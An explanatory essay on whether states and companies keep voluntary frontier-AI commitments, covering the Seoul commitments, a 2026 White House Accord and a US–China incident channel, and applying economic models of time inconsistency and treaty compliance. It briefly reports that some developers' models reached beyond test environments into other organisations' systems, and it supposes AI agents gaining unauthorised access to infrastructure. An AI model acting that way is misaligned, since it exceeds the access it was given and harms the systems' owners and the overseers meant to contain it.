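# Compliance with international commitments on frontier AI when nothing penalises drift

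## What has been promised on frontier AI, and what a breach costs

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable current general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models write software, answer questions in most fields of science and can carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Since 2023, the companies that build them and the governments of the countries where those companies operate have made public promises about how they will test, guard and control them. Most of these promises are voluntary. A company or a state joins by saying so in public, and the texts contain almost no penalties for stopping later.

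Most international commitments on frontier AI are promises of this kind. The European Union has binding rules backed by fines, but no treaty between the leading AI powers limits what anyone may build. Much therefore depends on whether parties keep their promises after joining. If they let compliance lapse, governments learn very little from a long list of signatures.

### Compute, thresholds and frameworks

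A commitment is a public promise by a state or company about its future conduct, whether or not it is legally binding. Proposals for controlling frontier AI are usually based on either how much computation goes into a model or how dangerous the finished model is.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and then by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins and very large runs need very large numbers of chips. It is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

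A safety threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a developer promises specific safeguards, a delay or a halt. For instance, a developer might promise that once a model can give a person with basic scientific training serious help in making a biological weapon, it will not release the model without stronger defences against misuse and theft. A company sets out its thresholds, and what it will do when a model reaches them, in a published document called a safety framework. Thresholds are closer than compute to what people worry about, but they are much harder to measure, and two honest testers can disagree about whether a model has crossed one.

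### Joining a commitment and keeping it

News coverage of a new agreement is nearly always about who signed. The entry condition is what a party must do or show to join, and it can be as little as letting a government list the company as a signatory. Compliance is conduct that matches what the commitment requires, whatever the reason for it. A company that would have tested its models anyway complies just as much as one that started testing because it signed.

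Drift is a party's gradual departure from a commitment it has joined. The party may carry out the commitment late or only in part, interpret its wording more narrowly, rewrite it, or leave. None of this requires bad faith, and some rewrites improve the commitment.

Verification means that someone other than the party to a commitment checks whether it is complying, and enforcement means penalising the party for breaking the commitment. Verification does not automatically lead to enforcement, though people often talk as if it does. When an auditor reports a fault to a company's directors, for example, that is verification, but nobody has yet penalised the company.

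### The main commitments

Most of the promises on frontier AI are in six sets of commitments. The White House commitments of 2023 and the White House Accord of 2026 are national promises that companies, nearly all of them American, made to the US government. Companies from several countries made the Seoul commitments, which two governments announced at an international summit. The G7 governments wrote the Hiroshima code for companies to follow. Only the summit declarations and the US–China arrangement contain promises by states to one another.

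| Who joined | What joining required | What is owed afterwards | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House commitments, 2023:** seven companies in July 2023, 16 a year later | Public agreement to eight promises | Testing before release, protection of unreleased models, public reports on capabilities and limits | The company, with outside testers it picks | No penalty in the text |
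| **G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023:** the G7 governments endorsed it; companies apply it if they wish | Nothing; a company may file a report on itself | Eleven actions, including risk assessment and incident reporting | The OECD publishes companies' own answers and does not audit them | No penalty |
| **Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024:** 16 companies, later 20 | Agreement to the text | A published safety framework, thresholds, and a halt in the extreme case | The company; it owes outside testing of its models, but no outside check on whether it complies | No penalty; a company that changes its approach owes a public explanation |
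| **Summit declarations, from 2023:** 28 governments at the first summit | Endorsement of a joint statement | Further cooperation and research | Nobody | Nothing |
| **White House Accord, September 2026:** six companies and President Trump | An executive's signature | Four layers of controls and audits | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No penalty, and no agency supervises |
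| **US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026:** the two governments | Agreement at a summit | Talks on risks and benefits; a channel for AI incidents | Nobody | Nothing stated |

The entries in the last column are much the same, but a breach can still have consequences. A company that breaks a well-known promise may lose staff, customers or the goodwill of a government. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that deceives consumers, and a public promise may count as deceptive if the company never meant to keep it. The commitments themselves don't provide for any of these consequences, which affect some companies more than others, and nobody can say in advance how severe they will be.

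### What companies promised in Seoul

The 2023 White House list mostly covered good practice, such as testing models with outside experts, protecting the weights (the files that contain a trained model), and helping users recognise AI-made images and sound. Ten months later, the companies at the Seoul summit affirmed nearly the same list and added firmer commitments. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company must assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It must set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it will keep risks below them, and state what it will do if a model reaches one. The companies also "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can bring the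 risk back under the threshold.

This promise to stop is the strongest sentence in any of the six, but the company controls every term in it. The company sets the threshold, taking input from governments "as appropriate", and runs or commissions the tests. It may carry on if, by its own assessment, the remaining risk is low enough. Each signatory must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking all this. It may withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, though it should still share more with trusted bodies such as its home government.

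The Seoul text allows companies' approaches to meeting the commitments to "evolve in the future", provided that they say so publicly and give reasons. That was sensible in 2024, when nobody knew how to measure these risks well and freezing a badly chosen threshold would have protected no one. But on a fair reading, a company can also loosen a threshold, publish its reasons and remain within the text. A footnote adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not name who should do the assessing.

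The scope of the commitments also shifts as AI advances, because they apply only to frontier models, which the text defines as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. If a signatory's models fall well behind its rivals', the commitments arguably no longer cover them, even if those models are more dangerous than any that existed when it signed.

Companies joined the Seoul commitments in May 2024 by agreeing to the text, but their safety frameworks were not due until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said the commitments would ensure transparency and accountability. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who was leading an international report on AI risk, called them an important step that would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".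 A spokesperson for the British technology department said the agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary promises were enough.

### The four layers of the White House Accord

Companies made their most recent promise on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Before the signing, according to Infosecurity Magazine, three of the signatories had reported tests in which their models reached beyond the test environment, in some cases into other organisations' systems.

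Each of the Accord's four layers checks the one beneath it. The first layer, at the bottom, consists of technical and operational controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It should also make sure that its models do not hack into systems. The second layer is an internal team that assesses whether those controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems found. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same assessment. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the internal and external reports and must ensure that the faults are fixed.

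The Accord's design for verification goes further than the Seoul commitments. At Seoul, companies affirmed that they would have outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour, but the text does not oblige them to let an outsider check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. But according to the National Law Review, the Accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence, no test methods and no duty to publish the results. It also does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds something serious. A company could hire a friendly auditor, give it narrow access, file the report and still claim to have all four layers.

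The Accord creates no legal duty or penalty, and it puts no federal agency in charge. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*, compared it to a constitution. The text mentions that codifying the steps in law may one day make sense. It also treats the measures as commitments by the companies rather than by the people who signed, so Jensen Huang's resignation as head of Nvidia in November 2026 does not change Nvidia's commitment.

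The Seoul text includes a level of risk at which a company must stop building, but none of the Accord's four layers does. The duty under the Accord is to find problems and fix them. Kumari reads the Accord as an attempt to strengthen safeguards without slowing development, which fits Trump's rejection of calls for a pause. Neither the Seoul text nor the four layers require a company to report its training compute.

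### What states have promised each other

States have promised each other far less than companies have promised governments. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 governments, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that Computer Weekly describes as a non-binding communiqué on deeper cooperation over AI risks. Several companies made a more concrete commitment there, agreeing to let the UK's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release. In Seoul, ministers said they would work towards shared thresholds for severe risk. The declaration from the Paris summit, which the United States and Britain declined to sign, contains no such thresholds. The Council of Europe's convention on AI binds the states that ratify it, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no limit on frontier models.

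This leaves a gap in the Seoul text. It says companies' thresholds should align with "relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party", but there are no such agreements on thresholds for frontier AI.

Part of the explanation is that companies have legislatures above them that may act if they promise nothing, while states do not. Policy also plays a part. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said after the September summit with China that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control" for the technology (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

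The arrangement Kratsios was commenting on is the nearest thing to a frontier AI commitment between the two leading powers, the United States and China. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November 2026, and to set up a channel between them for AI incidents. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers this in three sentences. The American fact sheet matches it in substance but has "super intelligence" where the Chinese has "AI". The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports, citing the Chinese commerce ministry, that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it and had already held a first session.

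The case for a channel is that if AI agents from one country broke into infrastructure in the other, it is unclear how either government would show that it had not ordered an attack, as Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But the September texts do not define an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was also unclear what kind of notice each side would give. Without those terms, it is hard to say what would count as a breach, and a government that kept quiet about a runaway agent could reply that the event was never an "incident".

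Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different ideas about which incidents the channel would cover. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on events that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an unintended cyberattack by an AI system that disables a hospital. The consultant Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems, which is a much lower bar. He said each government would first need a domestic rule requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on when to notify each other.

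Bessent gave a fuller agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he left open whether the incident channel was working yet.

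Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the two countries should communicate more to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention the AI safety channel. Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". In September he had taken a different position, saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump did not explain what the joint guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

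The most specific promise from Shenzhen is also the least documented. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks contains this promise. Two years earlier, in Lima, Xi and President Biden had agreed on something narrower, human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments have yet to settle which operations the Shenzhen promise counts as major and how much human participation is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor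 compliance.

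## Why joining can pay while complying does not

A party that joins a commitment usually gains something, such as a government's goodwill or some assurance about its rivals. If it keeps these benefits whether or not it follows the rules, they are a reason to join but not to comply. In August 2026 a contributor to an online forum published a small model that treats joining and complying as separate decisions.

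### Three choices for a developer

In the model, an AI developer can join an agreement and follow the rules, join and secretly break them, or stay out. V is the value of membership, c is the cost of compliance, G is the extra gain from breaking the rules, and H is the cost of hiding the breach. The original model also includes fines, but the payoffs here omit them because the commitments on frontier AI have none.

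| Choice | Payoff | With V = 0.48, c = 0.20, G = 0.35, H = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Join and follow the rules | V − c | 0.28 |
| Join and secretly depart from them | V + G − H | 0.73 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative, and the unit could be billions of euros. An honest developer has a reason to sign, because following the rules is worth 0.28 more than staying out. Once it has signed, though, it would do better still by departing, and the difference is 0.45. Subtracting one payoff from the other gives

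(V + G − H) − (V − c) = G + c − H

and V has dropped out. A developer that departs saves the cost of compliance and collects the gain, and it pays only for concealment. If membership became ten times as valuable, many more developers would want to join, but the advantage of departing would still be 0.45. In the model V grows with the share of frontier AI capacity that the agreement covers, so recruiting more signatories makes joining more attractive and does nothing for compliance.

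The value of membership, V, affects the decision to comply only if a breach can end membership. If a developer that departs from the rules loses its membership with probability p, complying is the better choice when pV is greater than G + c − H. With these numbers, p must be above 94%. If membership were worth 0.90, p would need to be just above 50%.

Some developers will comply without any penalty because H is greater than G + c, meaning that hiding a breach costs more than the breach is worth. A company that would have tested its models anyway has almost no compliance cost, and it will keep its promise if it also has little to gain from departing. But a company that loosens its rules openly, as the Seoul text allows, has nothing to hide, so H is close to zero and departing can be worthwhile. Rivals can see an open change and respond to it, which may reduce G.

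The model's author points out that it covers one developer making one decision with fixed values, and that it leaves out interactions between those values. That last omission matters a good deal because a company's gain from breaking a safety rule depends on what its rivals do next. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing AI firms, with a danger that depends on how far the leading firm's capabilities exceed a safety benchmark. In that model, a firm can sometimes gain by pausing alone, because its rival also wants to avoid a disaster and so has its own reason to hold back. But the firms can also end up racing, and faster progress on safety does not rule that out. So G may be smaller than the simple model suggests, or even negative, but nobody can count on that.

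### How a sincere promise comes undone

A developer in the three-choice model could sign while already intending to break the rules. Time inconsistency is a different problem, in which a party fully intends to comply when it makes a promise but prefers a different plan when the time comes to keep it.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the classic account. One of its examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. If the government could convince people that it would never pay for dams and levees, they would live elsewhere. But people know that once the houses are there, the government will want to protect them, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams and levees. The government's aims stay the same throughout, and it learns nothing new. Refusing flood protection was useful only for influencing where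 people built, so it has no use once they have built.

The general argument needs only two periods. Let x₁ and x₂ be what the public does in each period, let π₂ be the policy in the second period, and let S be the welfare of society. People act on what they expect, so x₁ depends partly on π₂. A government planning in advance takes account of this, and its calculation of the best π₂ includes the term

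(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The first factor is how much the expected policy changes the public's earlier behaviour. The bracket is what that change is worth to society, both directly and through its effect on later behaviour. By the second period, x₁ can no longer be changed, so a government that picks the best available action ignores the whole term and chooses a different policy from the one it planned, unless the term is zero. The term is zero only if the public doesn't respond to expected policy or its response makes no difference to welfare.

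In Kydland and Prescott's account, the problem arises because nothing makes later policymakers consider how expectations of their choices affected decisions people had already made. Kydland and Prescott reject short-sightedness as the explanation, since their policymaker considers the entire future at every step. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it does not depend on a conflict of interest.

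Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out how strong the temptation is for a central bank that has promised zero inflation. Inflation is costly, but a surprise burst of it can raise employment and reduce the real value of government debt. In their model the cost in each period is

(a/2) × inflation² − b × (inflation − expected inflation)

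where a measures the harm from inflation and b the benefit of surprise. Take a = 1 and b = 2. If people expect zero inflation and get it, the cost is 0. If they expect zero, the bank does best by creating inflation of 2, which brings the cost down to −2, a net gain. But people who understand the bank's position will expect inflation of 2 from the start. There is then no surprise and no benefit, and the cost is 2. By keeping its freedom to do the best thing each time, the bank ends up with the worst of the three results.

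*A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) describes discretion as the kind of rule that gives no guarantees about the government's future behaviour. By that definition, a safety framework that a company may rewrite whenever it likes is close to discretion, even if every sentence in it is worded as a rule.

### A promise to halt, in numbers

Suppose a company promises to stop training if a model reaches a certain safety threshold. If legislators believe the promise, they drop a stricter bill, and the company gains 5 now. When the threshold is reached, the company will lose 3 if it stops training, but only 1, from bad publicity and a few resignations, if it breaks the promise.

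When the company signs, it knows that legislators will drop the bill only if they expect the company to stop. Promising and stopping gives it 5 − 3 = 2, while making no credible promise gives it 0, so it sincerely prefers to promise and stop. Once a model reaches the threshold, the company already has the 5 and must choose between losing 3 by stopping and losing 1 by carrying on. It therefore carries on and ends up with 5 − 1 = 4.

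If the legislators foresee this, they pass the bill. The company never receives the 5, and it loses the 2 it would have gained if it could have committed itself to stopping. If the penalty for a breach rises from 1 to 4, the company will stop when the time comes. The legislators can rely on that, so the company finishes with 2. The heavier penalty makes the company better off, and the company never incurs it.

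A company gets credit for promising to halt development as soon as it publishes the promise, but has to act on it only if a model reaches the relevant threshold, possibly just as a rival is preparing a release. Several developers have made promises like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed 12 developers. In the versions it reviewed, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at critical capability thresholds, and Anthropic promised to pause training of more capable models. Most of the 12 had no clear, binding commitment to halt development if their safeguards proved insufficient, and the four best scored only 50% on this criterion.

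### Why people believe promises anyway

Outsiders can't see how much a breach would hurt a particular company. Many staff might leave one company if it broke its promise, while nobody would object at another with an almost identical safety framework. Outsiders who can't tell the two apart give both promises some credit. If they could, they wouldn't reward a promise that the party will later prefer to break.

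Suppose that 80% of signatories face a breach cost of 4 and will comply, while the others face a breach cost of 1 and will not. If outsiders scale the benefit of signing to the share that will comply, every signatory gets 4 instead of 5. A reliable company gives up 3 by complying and keeps 1. An unreliable company loses 1 by breaching and keeps 3, so it gains more from outsiders' trust than the companies that justify that trust. If the reliable share drops below 60%, the benefit is worth less than 3 and reliable companies lose by signing. Unreliable companies would still gain at a reliable share of 30%, but once reliable companies stop signing, outsiders have no reason to believe any signatory.

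A reliable party can try to set itself apart by doing something an unreliable one would find too expensive. In *Implementing Long-Term Climate Policy*, Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2009) give the example of the European Union, which promised to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020 whatever other countries did, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts. They read the unconditional promise as a costly signal that the EU was sincere and was staking its reputation on the target. An AI developer could send a similar signal by paying for safeguards well before any of its models needed them. But outsiders need more than sincerity on the day of signing, because the company in the worked example was sincere then too.

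### Telling the causes of drift apart

Time inconsistency is only one cause of drift, and from outside, several of the others look much the same.

| Cause | What happens | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Time inconsistency | The party means to comply, but performing costs more than a breach once it has the benefit | It departs when the cost falls due, without new facts about the risk |
| Insincere signing | The party never means to comply | It assigns no staff, money or plan to compliance from the beginning |
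| Free riding | The party enjoys the results of other parties' restraint and leaves the cost to them | It departs while urging everyone else to comply |
| Incapacity | The party wants to comply and cannot | It misses deadlines despite real effort, and does better with help |
| Change of leadership | New leaders do not share the aims of those who promised | The departure follows an election or a change of management |
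| Justified revision | New information shows that the promise no longer serves its purpose | It publishes the evidence, and would accept the same change from a rival |

People often confuse free riding with time inconsistency. Free riding means benefiting from what others do, so it needs at least two parties, whereas time inconsistency can affect someone acting alone. Hovi and colleagues give the example of a person who starts an exercise programme for their health. The whole programme is well worth the effort, but missing any one session does almost no harm and leaves the evening free for a concert. The same reasoning applies to every session, so someone who always follows it will skip them all.

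In AI, free riding and the inability to make credible promises can occur together. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes countries that free ride by benefiting when others restrict dangerous capabilities while wanting to keep their own advantage. It also argues that a company that sincerely wants to develop AI safely cannot credibly promise to maintain its standards without outside enforcement, because shareholders may later press it to cut corners. This second problem would remain even if the company had no competitors to free ride on. But the claim is too strong as a general rule, since a company that loses little by complying, or would struggle to hide a breach, may keep its standards without an enforcer.

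Time inconsistency can later leave a party unable to comply. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026), a review of research on long-term climate policy, reports that countries that miss early emissions cuts are more likely to involuntarily miss later targets. An AI developer that keeps putting off security work is in a similar position. When its model reaches the threshold, the developer may truthfully say that it can't install the promised safeguards in time, though it could have if it had started earlier.

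Justified revision is the hardest of these to identify. Hovi and colleagues do not count a change of plan as a failure of implementation when a party makes it because new information has shown the plan to be inadequate or inefficient. A plan can also provide for its own exceptions. Kydland and Prescott allow policies to depend on later observations, and a party that follows such a plan is consistent even though its conduct changes. There is a case for revision if the new information shows that the promised action would not reduce the risk. If it shows only that the action has become expensive, the party is in the position of the company in the worked example.

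It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's revision of its safety framework was justified. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers change these documents, quotes the company's stated aim of "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable in the current environment". If Anthropic had learned that halting alone would not reduce the danger because its rivals would carry on, the revision was at least partly justified. If halting would still have reduced the danger but had become too costly, time inconsistency is the better explanation. The phrase "current environment" fits both. A conditional commitment, which binds a party only if specified others do the same, would have made the case easier to judge, because the text would have stated in advance when rivals' conduct released the company.

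### Governments, elections and treaties

International agreements add difficulties that a single company does not face. Hovi and colleagues identify three obstacles to carrying out a long-term climate plan: time inconsistency, domestic politics and the lack of any authority above states.

To isolate time inconsistency, they imagine a single world government with no rivals and no negotiations. Even this government would struggle to keep to a plan whose benefits arrive only after several generations, because it would keep needing the money for financial crises, epidemics and poverty. People who doubted that it would persist would invest too little in the new economy. Promising less would make the government more believable but might not prevent the harm. The same trade-off appears in AI safety frameworks, where a heavily hedged promise is hard to break but also unsafe to rely on. For example,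 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes xAI as saying that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

Domestic politics makes matters worse because voters and industries often support a target and then oppose the measures needed to reach it. People react more strongly to a certain loss than to an equal gain, and a few firms facing a large cost organise more easily than a public facing a small benefit. A government with limited political capital may drop a measure that its target requires in order to save another programme. Sprinz and Tørstad find that research on climate policy mostly blamed governments for free riding on one another before the Paris Agreement of 2015, and has since paid more attention to conflicts between winners and losers inside each country. If the same is true of AI, a government might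 abandon a promise under pressure from its AI industry even if every other government were complying.

Elections can also replace a government that intended to comply with one that never wanted the commitment, so a country can reverse its position without anyone changing their mind. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a change of administration ended a 2023 US requirement that companies building powerful AI models share safety details with the government. Sprinz and Tørstad describe a model by the political scientist Johannes Urpelainen in which a government that favours environmental protection adopts stronger policies when it expects to lose power to opponents who don't. Because neither side can bind its successors in the long run, policy swings back and forth.

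Penalties are the obvious remedy between states, but states must first agree to them. Hovi and colleagues write that when one country refuses a strong enforcement system, the others may drop the system, weaken it until that country agrees, or go ahead without that country. But states with strong reasons to break the rules would probably have refused too, so those willing to accept strong enforcement tend to be the ones that need it least. This helps explain why so many commitments carry no penalties, although Hovi and colleagues acknowledge that repeated dealings can give states ways to punish one another without a central enforcer.

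### When a government wants to bind its successor

Harstad and Kessler (2024) show in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* that time inconsistency can help agreements as well as harm them. A government that expects its successors to do too little may join a treaty to bind them. It would not have this reason to join if it trusted them to follow its plan.

In their model, countries decide in each period how much to spend on reducing pollution. A number β measures how consistent a government's preferences are over time. At β = 1 a government wants its successors to do exactly what they will in fact choose to do. As β falls, the government in office is more and more inclined to leave costly action to later governments. Frequent changes of power and strong disagreement between parties both lower β. Harstad and Kessler first consider an ambitious treaty, in which each member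 takes full account of the harm it does to the other members, and they assume that it binds. The largest number of countries that will join, m, satisfies

m ≤ 2 + √(1 + (1 − β²)/r²)

where r is the harm that a country's pollution does to each other country, divided by the harm it does at home. At β = 1 the limit is three countries, which is a long-standing result in this field. Lower values of β raise it.

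They then drop the assumption that the treaty is binding and ask when members would still comply. The table applies their formulas to a case they also plot. In that case, a country's pollution harms each other country a tenth as much as it harms the country itself, governments discount each future period by 10%, and a breach has a 50% chance of leading the other members to abandon the treaty.

| β | Most countries that will join a binding treaty | Largest treaty whose members prefer to comply |
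|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | None |
| 0.8 | 8 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 12 | None |

With moderate inconsistency, eight countries would join and all would prefer to comply. Each member knows how little its own future governments would do if the treaty collapsed, so it has more to lose from a breach. When inconsistency is severe (very low β), even more countries want to join, but the immediate saving from a breach outweighs any later loss and the treaty fails. Higher participation can therefore come with better compliance or with none.

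The result also explains why countries sign agreements that give every member the same duties, regardless of how many join. The Ramsar Convention on wetlands came into force in 1975 with 23 countries and now has 172, although its basic obligations have hardly changed. Joining helps a government that wants to protect its own wetlands from its successors. In the standard theory, a new member gains nothing from such an agreement, because the others do no more than before. Harstad and Kessler cite evidence from trade policy that international rules helped the US government make commitments it could not have made alone. They also note that democracies, where power changes hands more often, sign more environmental treaties than other states. That pattern fits their theory, but pressure from voters and campaign groups could explain it equally well.

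How far this applies to frontier AI depends on where the harm falls and when the obligations begin. If a country's conduct harms every other country as much as itself, r is 1, and the formula for an ambitious treaty gives at most three members, however low β is. An AI system that might disable hospitals in its own country is closer to the wetlands case, while one that might help someone start a pandemic is closer to the global case. Governments in the model join more readily when the obligations begin after a delay, because the cost then falls on their successors, who are also the ones tempted to depart from the obligations.

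The theory also applies only if the agreement is harder to abandon than a domestic policy. If a government can already bind its successors at home, it loses the extra reason to join, and the limit goes back to three. If the agreement does not bind them either, joining does not help. Neither the US–China arrangement nor the Seoul commitments would do much to help leaders restrain their successors.

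## What meeting an entry condition shows about later conduct

Joining an agreement shows outsiders that a party was able and willing to meet the entry condition at the time. Whether they should expect it to comply five years later depends on why parties comply. Lawyers and political scientists have argued about this since the early 1990s, mostly using evidence from treaties on trade, weapons, pollution and money.

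### Two explanations for high compliance

Both sides of the debate over treaty enforcement accept that states usually comply with the treaties they sign, even though few treaties punish those that don't. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes conclude that treaties seldom depend on punishment to keep going. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) call this the managerial view, and summarise it before attacking it in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* On this view, a breach is "not necessarily, perhaps not even usually" deliberate. States lapse because the wording of a treaty is ambiguous, because they lack the money or staff to carry it out, or because social and economic changes beyond their control delay them. The managerial remedies are to settle disputes over meaning, help states that are struggling to comply, and make every state's conduct visible.

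Managerialists also doubt that sanctions do much good. Only major powers can impose them alone, and they work best against weak countries, so they look unfair. Retaliation over a minor lapse can start a long series of reprisals. Publicity may be enough, since a state that expects others to find out has less to gain from cheating.

Downs and colleagues accept the compliance record but question what it shows. They describe a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district with no cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But the orchestras with less rehearsal time may have switched to easier music. States similarly choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating promises they expect to break. A high rate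 of compliance may therefore mean only that they promised very little.

Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A party gains more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so deeper treaties need heavier penalties. In their example, two countries have tariffs of 100% and agree to reduce them. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5%, but even permanent retaliation can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

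Much of the record fits this enforcement view. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of American and Soviet land-based missile launchers, and the SALT II treaty that followed left room for nuclear arsenals to grow by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying gases came before countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Where rules became more demanding, as in world trade, enforcement also became stronger. Under the old trade agreement, the GATT, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members used sanctions only once. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, automatically authorises retaliation if the offender neither stops nor pays compensation.

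Some breaches are also hard to explain as confusion. Under the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, Japan and Italy each built a cruiser that exceeded its announced size by 20%.

But several arms treaties from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without any provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the treaties may have changed states' behaviour less than they seemed to. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. Nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so a critic can make almost any successful agreement look shallow by changing the estimate of what they would have done.

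An AI company that promises only the testing it already does will have a perfect compliance record, but governments can't tell from that record whether the company would halt a valuable training run.

### Signing the IMF's rule on payments

If the parties that join an agreement were already willing to comply, compliance will be high even if the agreement changes nobody's conduct. Researchers call this a selection effect, and they have argued for two decades about how large it is in one small part of international monetary law.

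Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. A government that accepts this obligation must let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest on foreign debt and other current transactions. Members accept it voluntarily and cannot later withdraw. The IMF offers no direct reward for accepting, and it seldom uses its formal powers against members that break the rule, partly because governments fear similar treatment if they vote to punish another member. Simmons argued that traders and investors enforce the rule instead, by preferring countries that keep public legal promises.

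Accepting the obligation seems to make a large difference in the raw figures. Between 1967 and 1997, governments that had accepted it restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations, compared with 76% for those that had not. Simmons controlled for measurable differences between the two groups, such as economic growth and use of IMF credit, and still found a gap of up to 27 percentage points.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data, which cover up to 133 countries. She pointed out that the IMF generally urges a member to sign only after it has removed most or all of its restrictions. Consistent with this, the share of eventual signatories with restrictions began to fall steeply about four years before they signed, from 70% to 31%. After she controlled for economic conditions, their conduct in those four years was statistically indistinguishable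 from that of countries that had already signed.

The harder problem is that some reasons for signing don't appear in any dataset. In simplified form, von Stein's method assumes that a government

- signs if w + μ > 0
- restricts payments if x + ε > 0

Here w and x are factors that researchers can measure, while μ and ε are factors they can't, such as how sincerely a government believes in open markets. If sincere governments are both more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments, μ and ε are negatively correlated, and an ordinary comparison counts the effect of their sincerity as an effect of the treaty. Von Stein estimated this correlation at −0.53 for signatories. After correcting for it, she found that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them and by almost nothing from the second year on. She attributed 31% to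 95% of the effect found by the standard method to selection.

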